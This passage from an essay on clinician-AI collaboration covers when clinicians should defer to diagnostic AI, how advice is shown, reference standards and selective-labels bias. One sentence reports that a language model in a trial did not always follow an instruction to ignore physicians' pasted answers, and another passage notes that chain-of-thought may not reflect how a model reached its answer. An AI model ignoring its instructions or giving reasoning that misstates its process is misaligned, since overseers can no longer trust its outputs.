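A physician can use the tree without a calculator and see exactly why it led to a decision. Gigerenzer and his colleagues cite it because it did at least as well as a much more complicated statistical formula. The order of the questions also reflects how harmful each mistake would be. A patient whose heart tracing has changed goes to coronary care even without chest pain. If the question about pain came first, a patient with a painless heart attack would go to a regular bed, and nobody would ask about the tracing.

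Amoretti and Lalumera interpret the decision tree as a useful form of confirmation bias, because the physician looks for signs of a heart attack at every step. That label is doubtful, since the tree's second question can rule out coronary care. The label also adds little, because a hospital can judge the tree by how many heart attacks it misses and how many patients it sends to coronary care unnecessarily.

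A deferral rule could also be a decision tree. For the hospital with 500 scans, the tree would apply only when the clinician and the AI disagree.

1. Does the clinician know a decisive fact that the AI did not have and that a colleague can check? If so, override the AI.
2. If not, is this a kind of scan that clinicians at this hospital have read better than the AI, such as scans taken after surgery? If so, override it. If not, defer.

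Suppose the answer to the first question is yes in 20 of the 80 disagreements, and the clinicians are right in 15 of them. Another 10 scans were taken after surgery, and the clinicians are right about 7. The AI is right about 42 of the remaining 50. Following the tree then leads to 64 correct decisions, compared with 50 if clinicians always followed the AI.

The gain depends on honest answers to the first question. If clinicians also claimed to have a decisive fact in 20 of the last 50 cases when they had none, they would lose about 14 correct decisions and almost all of the gain. Amoretti and Lalumera describe a better reason to override. In their example, a scan shows activity in the lymph nodes near the left armpit, which could mean that a cancer has spread, but the radiologist knows the patient has just had a COVID-19 vaccination on that side. The vaccination is a specific fact that a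 colleague can check, though it does not prove that the finding is harmless.

A short decision tree is a sensible first attempt at choosing between the clinician's judgment and the AI's when they disagree, provided the hospital tests it on new cases. The hospital has only 80 disagreements to learn from, and a complex model could easily mistake coincidences among them for patterns. The tree must also reflect how much harm each kind of mistake does. If missing a disease is bad enough to justify a further test whenever either the clinician or the AI suspects it, the tree only has to check whether a decisive fact already confirms or rules out the disease. Reading scans is a different task, and a simple tree's success against an older formula does not show that it could replace an AI trained on thousands of them.

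### What a list entry needs

To be useful for design, an entry in a list of biases needs to give the direction of the error, its size, the conditions under which it occurs and a prediction that a trial could prove wrong. Some findings nearly meet this standard. *Cognitive biases associated with medical decisions* reports an experiment by Redelmeier in which offering physicians several options made them 26 per cent less likely to prescribe a painkiller and 35 per cent less likely to recommend surgery on a neck artery. A designer could predict from this that physicians will prescribe less often when an AI suggests two similar drugs than when it suggests one.

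Most entries in lists of biases would need more work before they could guide design. The table uses Rainey's results for radiographers to turn the usual definition of automation bias into something a designer could test. The prediction in the last row is invented.

| What the entry needs | Usual definition of automation bias | A version a designer could test |
|---|---|---|
| direction | people follow wrong automated advice | accuracy falls on X-rays that the AI gets wrong |
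| size | none | 9.6 points for students, 4.3 for qualified staff |
| conditions | none | X-rays of the arm or hand, with the AI's verdict shown after the reader's own judgment |
| prediction | none | if readers must point to the abnormality before changing their answer, the loss halves and the gain from right advice stays the same |

The prediction has to cover correct advice too, because anything that makes clinicians more sceptical may also make them reject advice that is right. At the rates in Rainey's study, halving the loss from wrong advice would raise overall accuracy by about one percentage point, but if the gain from correct advice also shrank by two points, overall accuracy would fall slightly.

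## Deciding how and when the advice is shown

A radiologist who reads a scan before seeing the AI's advice may reach a different diagnosis from one who sees the advice first, even if both use the same software and follow the same rule for when to defer. Designers choose this order, and they also decide whether to show the AI's confidence or an explanation, whether to slow clinicians down, and how often to interrupt them.

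### Who judges first

Clinicians may anchor on the AI's advice if they see it first, or on their own answer if they judge first. *Who Goes First?* (2022) compared the two orders with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether the advice was right or wrong.

The most direct randomized comparison in physicians is *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026). Physicians averaged 85 per cent when they saw a language model's opinion first and 82 per cent when they saw it second. The seventy physicians worked through up to six written cases in an hour, using a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to compare its own reasoning with the physician's and list where the two agreed and disagreed.

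The three-point difference could easily be chance, because the researchers had planned the trial to detect a difference of ten. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher (95% CI 1.1 to 16). They also spent less time on each case, 631 seconds compared with 688 for those who judged the case first, but the difference was not significant. When the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions, the gap grew to 92 seconds.

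The 75 per cent score for physicians without AI came from the first answers of those who judged the case before seeing the AI's opinion, not from a separate group. After they saw that opinion, their scores for diagnosis and next steps rose in 36 per cent of cases and fell in 8 per cent. Some of the improvement may have come from looking at the case again.

Everett and colleagues' trial used the same cases and scoring scheme as Goh's first trial, in which ordinary GPT-4 barely helped physicians. They credit their redesigned workflow for the better result. But only about 8 per cent of their participants had never used generative AI, compared with 32 per cent of Goh's, so experience may explain part of the difference.

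In the same trial, the model's diagnoses often matched the physicians' when it answered after them. Physicians had pasted their own answers into the chat, and the model did not always follow an instruction to ignore them. A hospital can avoid this by having the software finish its answer before it receives the clinician's, and hide that answer until she has committed to her own.

*Five Degrees of Separation* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2025) compared the two orders in two other tasks, both with a simulated AI. Fourteen radiologists read 240 knee scans, half in each order, and 44 doctors and other medical staff read 20 heart tracings in one order or the other. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last column is simulated from the clinicians' recorded answers. In that simulation, nobody sees the AI's verdict, and a second clinician decides whenever the first disagrees with it.

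| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Clinician judges first | AI's answer first | AI's answer hidden, second reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| knee MRI | 76 | 80 | 77 | **84** | 87 |
| heart tracings (ECG) | 54 | 70 | 66 | **82** | 63 |
| spinal X-rays | 79 | 78 | 88 | not tested | 89 |
| endoscopy | 77 | 82 | 80 | not tested | 85 |

In both tasks, clinicians did better when they saw the AI's answer first, and were more accurate than the AI alone. However, the ECG result looks too good. If clinicians are right 54 per cent of the time, the AI is right 70 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, someone who always chose correctly between their answers would be right only 86 per cent of the time. The clinicians who saw the AI's answer first may have been better at reading ECGs, but nobody can check this because they never recorded an answer without it.

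In all three comparisons with human clinicians, the AI was more accurate. Showing its answer first may have helped partly because it made clinicians agree with the AI more often, which could do harm if the AI were less accurate than they are. A hospital therefore has some reason to show the advice first if its default is to follow the AI, and after the clinician's own answer if its default is to follow the clinician.

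Evaluators also need a record of clinicians' first judgments, but collecting one for every patient roughly doubles the number of judgments clinicians make. The hospital could instead ask for a first judgment on a random tenth of cases, which would give it 500 complete records from 5,000 scans a year.

Hiding the AI's advice from the first reader protects them entirely from automation bias. A second reader then settles any disagreement between the first reader and the AI. On the knee scans, clinicians and the AI agreed 68 per cent of the time, so about a third of the scans would need a second reader. The arrangement did badly on ECGs because second readers were right only 54 per cent of the time, little better than chance.

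Advice can also appear while the physician is still questioning the patient, as in the simulated consultations of Cusacovich and colleagues. She may then ask about a symptom she would have overlooked, or stop asking too soon. Because she has not yet formed a judgment, her records will not show which of these happened.

### Confidence signals

Designers add confidence signals so that clinicians will check doubtful advice more closely than sound advice. Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested two such signals together in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a June 2026 preprint. Seventy-two physicians with training in AI each worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendation for each one. The researchers had planted clinically significant errors in three of the six recommendations.

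One part of the design was a statement of ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, meant to keep physicians from expecting too much of it. The other was a traffic light for each recommendation, shown with a confidence rating averaged across three language models. The trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences lists these as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, so one of the three models rating the advice had also supplied it. The light was red if the average rating was below ChatGPT's test accuracy, green only if it was 100 per cent, and orange in between.

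Reviewers blinded to group assignment scored the physicians' answers for diagnosis, supporting and opposing evidence, and next steps. Physicians who saw the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw the recommendations alone (95% CI 1.4 to 13.9). *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, an earlier trial by the same team, found that planted errors lowered scores by 11.6 points, so the gain is large enough to matter.

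Because every physician in the treatment group saw both signals, the trial cannot show which one worked. The statement about accuracy takes almost no work to add, while the traffic light requires three extra model ratings for each recommendation. A four-group trial comparing neither signal, each signal alone, and both together could show whether a hospital needs the traffic light.

Planted errors are also unusually easy for other models to catch, because the researchers introduced them and the checking models were not especially likely to make the same mistakes. When a model makes an error of its own, similar models may make it too. Suppose ChatGPT's test accuracy is 85 per cent and the three checkers are 95, 92 and 90 per cent confident in a wrong diagnosis. The light would be orange, as it would be for most sound advice.

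The 7.6-point gain is an average over right and wrong advice, so results could have worsened when the advice was right. The table shows two hypothetical breakdowns of that average and what each would mean in a hospital where only 10 per cent of the advice is wrong.

| Change in score when advice is wrong | Change when advice is right | Average in the trial | Average at the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
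| +15.2 | 0 | +7.6 | **+1.5** |
| +20.0 | −4.8 | +7.6 | **−2.3** |

In the second row, the signals make physicians more suspicious of all the advice, whether right or wrong. This helps when half of the advice is wrong, as in the trial, but does harm when nearly all of it is right. Before a hospital adopts the design, it needs separate results for right and wrong advice, preferably from a trial that uses the AI's own errors.

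### Explanations

An explanation might help a clinician recognize bad advice by showing what the AI relied on. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a 2023 *JAMA* trial, before their experiment on hiding predictions. They gave 457 US clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure with an AI's predictions, and randomly chose about half to see heat maps showing which areas of the chest X-ray had influenced the AI. Some predictions came from deliberately biased models, such as one that overdiagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or older.

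Without AI, the clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time. The ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 points without heat maps and 4.4 points with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without heat maps and 9.1 points with them. The roughly two-point difference that heat maps made with the biased models could be chance. The trial does not rule out a somewhat larger benefit, but most of the harm remained.

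*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a later review of AI in medical education, concludes that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and occasionally increase trust in wrong advice. It also reports that people defer more when advice is harder to check. This may be why heat maps have been disappointing. A heat map shows the radiologist where to look, but she still has to decide whether the shadow there is a tumour.

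Language models raise a different problem when they generate chain-of-thought, the intermediate text that comes before an answer. In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue that readers may credit a model with understanding and defer to it because this text resembles a person thinking aloud. The text does not always reflect how the model arrived at the answer, and users often see only a summary of it. The paper recommends discouraging people from asking models for reasons at all.

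Their recommendation rests on an argument rather than an experiment, and it goes too far for clinical use. If a model recommends urgent treatment and cites a dangerously high potassium level, the physician can check the blood test, even if the stated reason did not influence the recommendation. In Everett's trial, a model's answer described a patient with a temperature of 99.6°F (37.6°C) as having a fever. A physician noticed and corrected the error, which she could not have done if the answer had contained only a diagnosis.

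A poor explanation can also discredit good advice. In a 2024 experiment by Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues, 22 master's students solved logic puzzles with a simulated chatbot. When the chatbot's answer was right, they did worse if its explanation was irrelevant than if it was sound. They were about equally confident in both cases, so they apparently did not notice the harm. However, the two kinds of explanation came with different puzzles, so some of the gap may be due to differences in difficulty.

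An explanation of the AI's advice is most useful when it points to something the clinician can check, such as a test result or an earlier scan. Checking takes time, so a hospital should not count explanations as a safeguard if it gives clinicians no time to check them.

### Making clinicians stop and think

Cognitive forcing functions are features that make a person think before accepting advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues tested three of them on 199 online volunteers who were choosing substitute ingredients to cut the carbohydrates in meals. Some volunteers had to click to see the AI's suggestion, some had to decide before seeing it, and some had to wait for it.

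These volunteers followed wrong suggestions less often than others who saw the suggestion and an explanation at once. The benefit was greater for those who enjoy effortful thinking, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. A clinician who dislikes a delay may bypass it, particularly late in a shift. The experiment shows that forcing can reduce overreliance, but it doesn't show whether this holds for experts with patients waiting.

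Researchers in Milan have tested such obstacles, which they call friction, on clinicians. In *Never tell me the odds* (2024), Cabitza, Natali and colleagues withheld the AI's diagnosis. Sixteen orthopaedists looked for fractures in 18 spinal X-rays and recorded a diagnosis for each. The software then showed three similar past cases with known diagnoses, two that supported the clinician's answer and one that contradicted it.

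When 16 orthopaedists judged 18 images and were then shown similar cases without an AI verdict, they changed 16 of their 288 answers, 11 for the better and 5 for the worse. Accuracy rose from 78.8 to 80.9 per cent, which could be due to chance. In the spinal X-ray study by Cabitza and colleagues, which had the same number of orthopaedists and images, clinicians who saw an AI's verdict after making their own judgement improved from 79 to 88 per cent. That is a net gain of about 26 correct answers in 288, compared with 6 from the similar cases. Withholding the verdict may help clinicians keep their skills, but on these figures it gives up most of the improvement in accuracy.

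Another Milan study, *Let me think!* (2023), still showed clinicians the AI's advice but added a reason to doubt it. After 16 orthopaedists had seen the advice and a heat map, the software showed them two similar X-rays, one that the AI had diagnosed correctly and one it had got wrong. They changed about 4 per cent of their decisions, more often for the worse, and accuracy fell slightly. The experienced clinicians made more of the harmful changes, yet found the examples more useful than their junior colleagues did. One success and one failure are a poor guide to the AI's reliability, because clinicians would see one of each whether it was right about half of such cases or 95 per cent.

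Radiologists may still prefer some friction. Rubegni, Natali and colleagues had 11 radiologists in Switzerland try two prototypes with MRI cases. One offered a single diagnosis, and the other offered three or four with evidence for each. The radiologists thought the second would fit much better into their work and was no harder to use. This is encouraging for adoption, but it does not show that their diagnoses would improve. In the study of similar past cases, residents rated the software more useful than specialists did, but no resident became more accurate.

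### How often to interrupt

Alert fatigue occurs when clinicians receive so many warnings that they start to dismiss them without checking. In a 2017 study of primary care, Ancker and colleagues found that each additional reminder during a visit made clinicians about 30 per cent less likely to accept a given one.

Risk models can easily produce too many alerts. For example, the sepsis model that Wong and colleagues evaluated in 2021, which had an area under the curve of 0.63, triggered alerts in 18 per cent of hospital stays but missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. Only about 12 per cent of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

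Showing more alerts can mean finding fewer cases, because clinicians may check a smaller share of them. This can happen even when each alert seems worthwhile on its own. If a missed case is ten times as harmful as a needless check, the action threshold is 9.1 per cent, so a 12 per cent chance of sepsis seems to justify an alert. But suppose a ward gets 10 alerts a day, 3 of them for patients with sepsis, and clinicians check 90 per cent. They find 2.7 of those patients on average. If the hospital lowers the alert threshold, the ward might get 40 alerts a day, 5 of them for patients with sepsis. If clinicians then check only 40 per cent, they find 2 on average.

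A warning about the AI's own advice can cause the same problem. Suppose a traffic-light warning turns red for 80 per cent of wrong recommendations and 10 per cent of right ones. In a trial where half of the recommendations are wrong, 89 per cent of the red lights are justified. If only 5 per cent are wrong, 30 per cent of the red lights are justified (40 of 135 for every 1,000 recommendations). Clinicians who learn that most red lights are false alarms may stop looking at them.

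One remedy is to interrupt the clinician only when the AI disagrees with her first judgment. At the hospital with 500 scans, this would reduce the interruptions from 500 to 80, and the AI would be right in 50 of those. But she would soon learn that no alert means the AI agrees with her. They were both wrong about 30 of the other 420 scans, and those errors become harder to correct if she treats the lack of an alert as confirmation. Less urgent advice can wait in a list that she opens when she has time, as long as someone checks that she opens it.

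### Choosing a design

The table compares the main options.

| Choice | What it protects against | How well it is supported | Where it backfires |
|---|---|---|---|
| clinician judges first | anchoring on wrong advice | it reduces agreement with the AI, but has not raised accuracy above that of the opposite order | the AI is more accurate and she clings to her own answer |
| AI's answer first | rejecting right advice | better in two small studies and on part of the score in a third, always with an AI more accurate than the clinicians | the AI is the weaker of the two, or nobody records unaided judgments |
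| AI's answer hidden, second reader for disagreements | automation bias in the first reader | promising simulations in three of four tasks | readers are often wrong, or no second reader is free |
| accuracy statement and traffic light | accepting wrong advice | one randomized preprint with planted errors | the checking models share the error, or most red lights are false alarms |
| heat map or written reasons | accepting or rejecting advice without checking it | little protection in a large trial | a wrong answer looks well founded, or a poor reason discredits a right one |
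| similar past cases, no verdict | automation bias | one small study, with a gain that could be chance | the verdict would have corrected more errors |
| compulsory click or delay | accepting advice without thought | good evidence from lay volunteers, little from clinicians | busy clinicians find a way round it |
| fewer interruptions | ignoring important alerts | studies of ordinary practice, mostly of older software | clinicians take silence as an all-clear |

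## Finding out who was right

If a hospital records the clinician's first judgment, the AI's advice and the final decision, it can tell how often they disagreed. To test a rule for when to defer, it also needs the true diagnosis, which it often doesn't have. A radiologist who dismisses a shadow the AI marked usually sends the patient home. Unless the patient falls ill and returns to the same hospital, nobody there learns whether the shadow was a tumour.

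### Four reference standards

Evaluators usually take the true diagnosis from tissue samples, the later course of the illness, an expert panel or the hospital's discharge code.

| Reference standard | How long it takes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| tissue from a biopsy or operation | days to weeks | patients whom nobody sampled, and disease outside the sample |
| later course of the illness | weeks to years | slow disease, illness that clears up by itself, and patients who go elsewhere |
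| expert panel | weeks to months, and many hours of the experts' time | disease that does not show in the records the panel receives |
| discharge code | days | whatever the treating clinician missed |

Biopsy results come closest to showing who was right, but they exist only for patients whom somebody decided to biopsy, so evaluators often combine them with follow-up. In the UK test of CoDoC, for example, researchers followed women for 39 months after the mammogram. A shorter period would have left out more slow-growing cancers, while a longer one would have included more cancers that began after the mammogram, which neither the reader nor the AI could have seen.

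Discharge codes are quick and cheap to collect but nearly useless for judging overrides. A clinician who dismisses a warning of pneumonia will not enter pneumonia as the diagnosis, so almost every override counts as correct by this standard. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a similar problem in a study of scans for faulty shunts, the tubes that drain fluid from the brain. The study judged the scans against clinicians' decisions to operate, but clinicians often use the scans to make that decision. This is incorporation bias, in which the result being tested forms part of the standard for judging it.

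### Why a panel should not see the AI's advice

For many diseases no single test is decisive, so researchers ask several experts to review each patient's records and agree on a diagnosis. *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* (Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 81 studies that did this. Most panels had two or three members. Only 53 of the studies reported whether the panel saw every result. The panel saw every result in 21 of those studies, and in 23 the researchers withheld the result of the test they were evaluating.

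A panel judging who was right may defer to the AI if it sees the AI's advice. Suppose a clinician and an AI disagree about a yes-or-no diagnosis in 100 patients, and each is right about 50. If the panel accepts the AI's wrong answer for 20 of the patients the clinician got right, the AI will seem to have been right 70 times and the clinician 30. The hospital may then tell clinicians to defer to an AI that is no better than they are. A panel that knows the clinician's final decision can wrongly defer to the clinician in the same way, so the hospital should hide both the advice and the decision from the panel.

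*METRIC (MREnterography or ulTRasound in Crohn's disease)*, the protocol for a study of two kinds of bowel scan, warns that a panel may misdiagnose the patient if the scans are withheld. The risk is usually smaller when AI advice is withheld, because the panel can still examine the scan without the AI's marks. But if the AI detects a pattern that no expert can see, the panel will count its correct advice as an error. Only a tissue sample or the later course of the illness could then show that the AI was right.

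A panel can also decide twice, first without the AI's advice and then with it. The hospital would score the AI against the first verdict and compare the two verdicts to see how far the advice swayed the experts. Only two of the studies that Bertens and colleagues reviewed used this method, and the METRIC researchers thought it would take too much time in a large study. A hospital could reduce the work by having experts judge cases individually and meet only to discuss the difficult ones.

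The experts should also state how sure they are. If they give each of 10 patients a 60 per cent chance of disease but have to answer yes or no, they will record 10 sick patients when probably about 6 are sick. Jenniskens and colleagues used simulations to examine how forcing yes-or-no answers can bias estimates of a test's accuracy (abstract in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers (MEMTAB) 2018*).

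Even if the panel never sees the AI's advice, the advice can affect its verdict if the panel relies on a later diagnosis by a doctor who had read it. *Optimizing the use of expert panel reference diagnoses in diagnostic studies* notes that many dementia studies use the diagnosis at follow-up as their standard without making clear whether the doctors who made it knew the result of the test under study. An AI warning that stays in a patient's record could influence later doctors in the same way.

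### Overridden warnings that nobody checks

When a clinician orders a test after the AI has cleared a patient, the result shows who was right, but when the clinician decides against a test despite the AI's warning of disease, there is no result. Medical researchers use the term "verification bias" for the error this can cause. In machine learning it is called the selective labels problem, after *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) by Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues.

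*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) used bail as its main example, with data on 758,027 defendants in New York City whom judges had either released or jailed before trial. An algorithm predicted who would fail to appear in court. Judges released nearly half of the 1 per cent of defendants it rated riskiest, and 56 per cent of those released failed to appear. The researchers could therefore check the algorithm's warnings about people whom judges had released, but not about those they had jailed, because no one could observe whether the jailed defendants would have come to court.

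Kleinberg and colleagues point out that the classic comparisons of experts with formulas largely ignored this problem. In his study of parolees, for example, Burgess could count successes and failures only among men who had left prison.

Missing test results can reverse a hospital's conclusion about whether its clinicians were right to override the AI. Suppose clinicians override 200 positive AI warnings about a disease. Forty of the patients are tested later, perhaps because their symptoms persist, and 12 have the disease. If a miss is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, clinicians should act when the probability of disease is above 9.1 per cent. Since 30 per cent of the tested patients had the disease, the overrides look like a serious mistake.

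But doctors had a reason to test those 40 patients, and the other 160 may be much healthier. The table shows how the result depends on those 160. It counts ten units of harm for each sick patient whose warning the clinician overrode, and one unit for each healthy patient who would have had a false alarm if she had deferred.

| Share of the 160 untested patients who are sick | Sick patients among all 200 | True rate | Harm from overriding | Harm from deferring |
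|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12 | 6% | **120** | 188 |
| 2% | 15.2 | **7.6%** | **152** | 184.8 |
| 15% | 36 | **18%** | 360 | **164** |
| 30%, as among the tested | 60 | 30% | 600 | **140** |

The clinicians were right as a group to override the warnings if less than 3.9 per cent of the 160 untested patients, or just over 6 people, are sick. They were therefore right if the rate is 2 per cent, but should have deferred if it is 15 per cent. Collecting more records of the same kind would not help, because 2,000 overrides with 400 later tests would leave the same doubt about the untested patients.

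### Ways to fill the gap

The most direct remedy is to test a random sample of the patients who would otherwise go untested. Because the sample is random, it represents the rest, provided that few patients refuse. If 8 of 50 such patients are sick, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 7 to 29 per cent. The whole interval is above 3.9 per cent, so the clinicians override too often. If only 1 of the 50 is sick, the interval runs from nearly zero to 11 per cent, and the hospital can't tell whether they do. It would need about 400 random tests to distinguish a rate of 2 per cent from one of 3.9 per cent. It can do this with a blood test, but not with a biopsy that carries a serious risk.

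Fixed follow-up avoids additional invasive tests. The hospital contacts every patient after the same interval, such as 90 days, whether or not anyone is worried about them. This works if the disease would have become apparent by then and few new cases develop in the meantime. Linking hospital records to cancer registries and death records also finds patients who went elsewhere, as long as the records are complete and correctly matched, but registries don't include undiagnosed cancers.

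A hospital that cannot trace everyone can still calculate upper and lower bounds on the true rate. In the example, the rate is 6 per cent if none of the untested patients is sick and 86 per cent if all of them are. Deferring could therefore have done between 68 units more harm than overriding and 1,692 units less. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) explains that the width of this range depends on the number of cases in which the AI would have decided differently and nobody observed the outcome. Here the width is 160 patients times 11 units, because for each patient overriding may have either caused a miss, which does ten units of harm, or prevented a false alarm, which does one.

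Further assumptions narrow the bounds. If clinicians tested the patients who worried them most, the untested patients are probably no more likely to have the disease than the tested ones, and the true rate is between 6 and 30 per cent. The threshold is still inside that range. But if follow-up finds that 7 of the 160 untested patients had the disease when the AI gave its warning, then at least 19 of the 200 had it, or 9.5 per cent, and deferring would have been better however many of the others were sick. Showing that the overrides were justified takes much more follow-up, because the hospital has to rule out disease in nearly all the untested patients.

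Comparing clinicians who test at different rates is another way to learn about untested patients. Suppose 1,000 patients with AI warnings go by chance to clinicians who test 20 per cent of them, and 1,000 similar patients go to clinicians who test 50 per cent. The first group finds 60 cases in 200 tests, and the second finds 90 in 500. The second group therefore finds 30 more cases with 300 more tests, a rate of 10 per cent. That is just above the action threshold, so the first group overrode too many warnings.

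This comparison works only if the two groups of patients are equally sick and the clinicians who test more would test everyone their colleagues would. Even then, it provides no information about the 500 patients the second group of clinicians left untested.

Kleinberg and colleagues compared New York judges of differing leniency because the assignment of cases there depends largely on which judge is working that day. The second most lenient fifth of judges jailed more people than the most lenient fifth. They could have reached their higher rate by jailing additional defendants only from the 12 per cent the algorithm rated riskiest, but just a third of the additional people they jailed came from that group. The judges were therefore ranking defendants differently from the algorithm, not just accepting less risk.

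### Testing for heart attacks

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, applied several of these remedies in a study of 246,265 emergency visits to a large US hospital between 2010 and 2015. Physicians had to decide whom to test for a new blockage in the heart's arteries, using either a stress test or catheterization, an invasive X-ray examination. They tested patients after 2.9 per cent of visits. The researchers counted a test as positive if the patient then received a stent or bypass surgery, as 14.6 per cent of the tested patients did.

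A model used 16,405 pieces of information, including earlier diagnoses and laboratory results, to predict which tests would be positive. The researchers compared its predictions with physicians' decisions about patients it had not been trained on. Where the physicians and the model disagreed, we can ask who was right, as we would with an override, although the physicians never saw the predictions and so were not overriding advice.

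When physicians had ordered a test, its result could be used to check who was right. Among tested patients, only 1 per cent of the tenth with the lowest predicted risk tested positive, compared with 55 per cent of the highest-risk tenth. Testing the lowest-risk fifth cost about $1.35 million for each year of life gained, compared with $46,000 for the highest-risk fifth. Physicians were testing many patients who were unlikely to benefit.

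Physicians also left many apparently high-risk patients untested. The model predicted that testing these patients would produce 2,738 more positive results, ten times the 266 that physicians had found in the same sample. Mullainathan and Obermeyer considered this implausible. Physicians had seen electrocardiograms (ECGs), which the model lacked. When the researchers added the ECGs for patients who had them, predicted risk fell for all the highest-risk untested patients. A hospital that judged overrides by the AI's own predictions would make the mistake the researchers avoided, which is to assume that those predictions are correct.

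The researchers looked at what happened to untested patients over the next 30 days, counting deaths, dangerous heart rhythms and heart attacks that doctors diagnosed late. Under common clinical rules, doctors should consider a test if the risk of such an event is above 2 per cent. The rate was 1.1 per cent among all eligible untested patients but 8.3 per cent in the two groups with the highest predicted risk, which made up about 1 per cent of the untested. Death records covered patients wherever they died, but the researchers could count other events only if the patient returned to the same health system, so the true rates may have been higher.

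Physicians might have recognized the danger but judged these patients too frail for invasive treatment. To check, the researchers looked at untested patients who had not even had an ECG, a cheap and harmless test that physicians order at the slightest suspicion of heart trouble. In the highest-risk quarter, 4.3 per cent of these patients had an event, compared with 7.5 per cent of all untested patients. The lower rate shows that physicians had information the model lacked, but it was still twice the level at which the rules recommend considering a test.

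Some emergency teams tested more patients than others, so the researchers also compared shifts. More testing made no significant difference to patients on average. Among the highest-risk fifth of patients, however, the one-year death rate was 2.6 percentage points lower on shifts with the most testing than on those with the least, a reduction of about a third.

The direction of this result is more convincing than its size. In one of the paper's examples, high-risk patients had a 19.9 per cent chance of being tested on the shifts that tested most and a 16.8 per cent chance on those that tested least. If the difference in deaths came from a gap that small, almost every additional test would have had to save a life. Another of the paper's estimates implies a wider gap, but some of the difference in deaths may still be due to chance. Better overall care on the shifts that tested most is a less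 likely explanation, because lower-risk patients did not benefit in the same way.

The amount of undertesting is also uncertain. Depending on which patients they assumed would benefit, Mullainathan and Obermeyer estimated that physicians should have added between 15.6 and 99.5 per cent to the number of tests they ordered. A check on data from 4.4 million Medicare visits, which did not include ECGs or laboratory results, again found both too much and too little testing.

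*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explores another remedy, using experts' consistent decisions to fill in missing outcomes. This works only if consistent decisions tend to be correct. But Mullainathan and Obermeyer found that physicians gave too much weight to obvious symptoms such as chest pain. If most physicians share that habit, they will consistently overlook the same patients, and their agreement will hide the error.

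### Which diagnoses a hospital can check

Heart attacks suit this kind of study because an untreated blockage often does serious harm within weeks, and hospital and death records capture much of that harm. Bleeding in the digestive tract has the same advantage. A hospital can check for tuberculosis with a sputum test, which is safe enough to offer to a random sample, and it can repeat the X-ray of a suspected fracture. Biopsies and registries provide a good standard for breast cancer, but by the end of a three-year follow-up, the hospital may have replaced the software it was evaluating.

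Other diagnoses have no equally reliable standard. Of the 81 panel studies that Bertens and colleagues reviewed, 30 covered psychiatric disorders, and half of those were on dementia. No single test can show both whether Crohn's disease is present in the small bowel and how far it extends. *Early-Onset Neonatal Sepsis* found that in 10 of 18 studies of a blood test, the comparison test was also part of the reference standard. Only 2 of the 18 reported whether the people interpreting one result knew the other.

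For these diseases, a hospital can use a panel of experts who have not seen the AI's advice, but it should measure how often they agree before they confer. If two experts agree on only 80 per cent of patients, a finding that the AI matched the panel on 85 per cent and clinicians did so on 82 per cent is weak evidence that the AI is better.

Comparing AI advice with the patient's actual diagnosis, even when that diagnosis is reliable, can fail to show whether the advice was useful. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that an incorrect AI diagnosis may still prompt a test or an early follow-up visit that helps the patient. For example, if a false warning of pneumonia leads to a scan that reveals a blood clot, an evaluator who records only whether the patient had pneumonia will count the advice as an error.

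A reference standard also cannot settle disagreements about treatment, such as whether to give blood thinners to the 75-year-old with a small clot in the lung. The hospital would have to compare outcomes between similar groups of patients who received different treatments, preferably in a randomized trial.

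## Testing the rule on real patients

Once a hospital can establish whether the clinician or the AI was right, it can find out whether its deferral rule improves care. The safest order is to test the rule on past cases, then run it silently alongside normal care, and let it affect treatment only in a randomized trial.

### Replay and silent running

In a replay, the hospital applies the rule to past cases with known diagnoses. The hospital with 500 scans could replay its decision tree, which lets a clinician override the AI only if she knows a decisive fact or the scan is a type that clinicians read better than the AI. Clinicians who chose freely were right in 40 of the 80 disagreements, and the tree was right in 64. If the tree was equally accurate whether or not the clinicians had been right, it would have corrected 32 of their wrong decisions and changed 8 correct ones to wrong ones.

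These figures overstate how well the tree works if the hospital looked at the same 80 disagreements when writing it, so a fair replay needs cases that nobody used to write the rule. A reviewer also has to judge from each record whether the clinician knew a decisive fact, and may find such facts too easily if they already know the diagnosis. Even a careful replay shows only what would have happened if clinicians had followed the rule.

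In silent running, the software assesses current patients, but nobody treating them sees its advice. Clinicians record their judgments as usual, and a computer logs what the rule would have required. The hospital can then discover problems that don't show up in cleaned-up past records, such as scans that reach the software too late or a new scanner that lowers the software's scores. It also learns how many decisions the rule would change, which it needs to know to plan a trial. Before starting, the hospital has to decide whether anyone will intervene if the AI detects something urgent that the clinician has missed.

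Silent running cannot show how clinicians would behave under the rule, because they never see the AI's advice. Under the rule, they might claim to have decisive facts when they do not, or take less care over a first judgment that the AI is likely to overrule.

### Four groups to compare

A full trial would have four groups, or arms.

| Arm | Who decides | What a comparison with the row above measures |
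|---|---|---|
| usual care | the clinician, without AI | |
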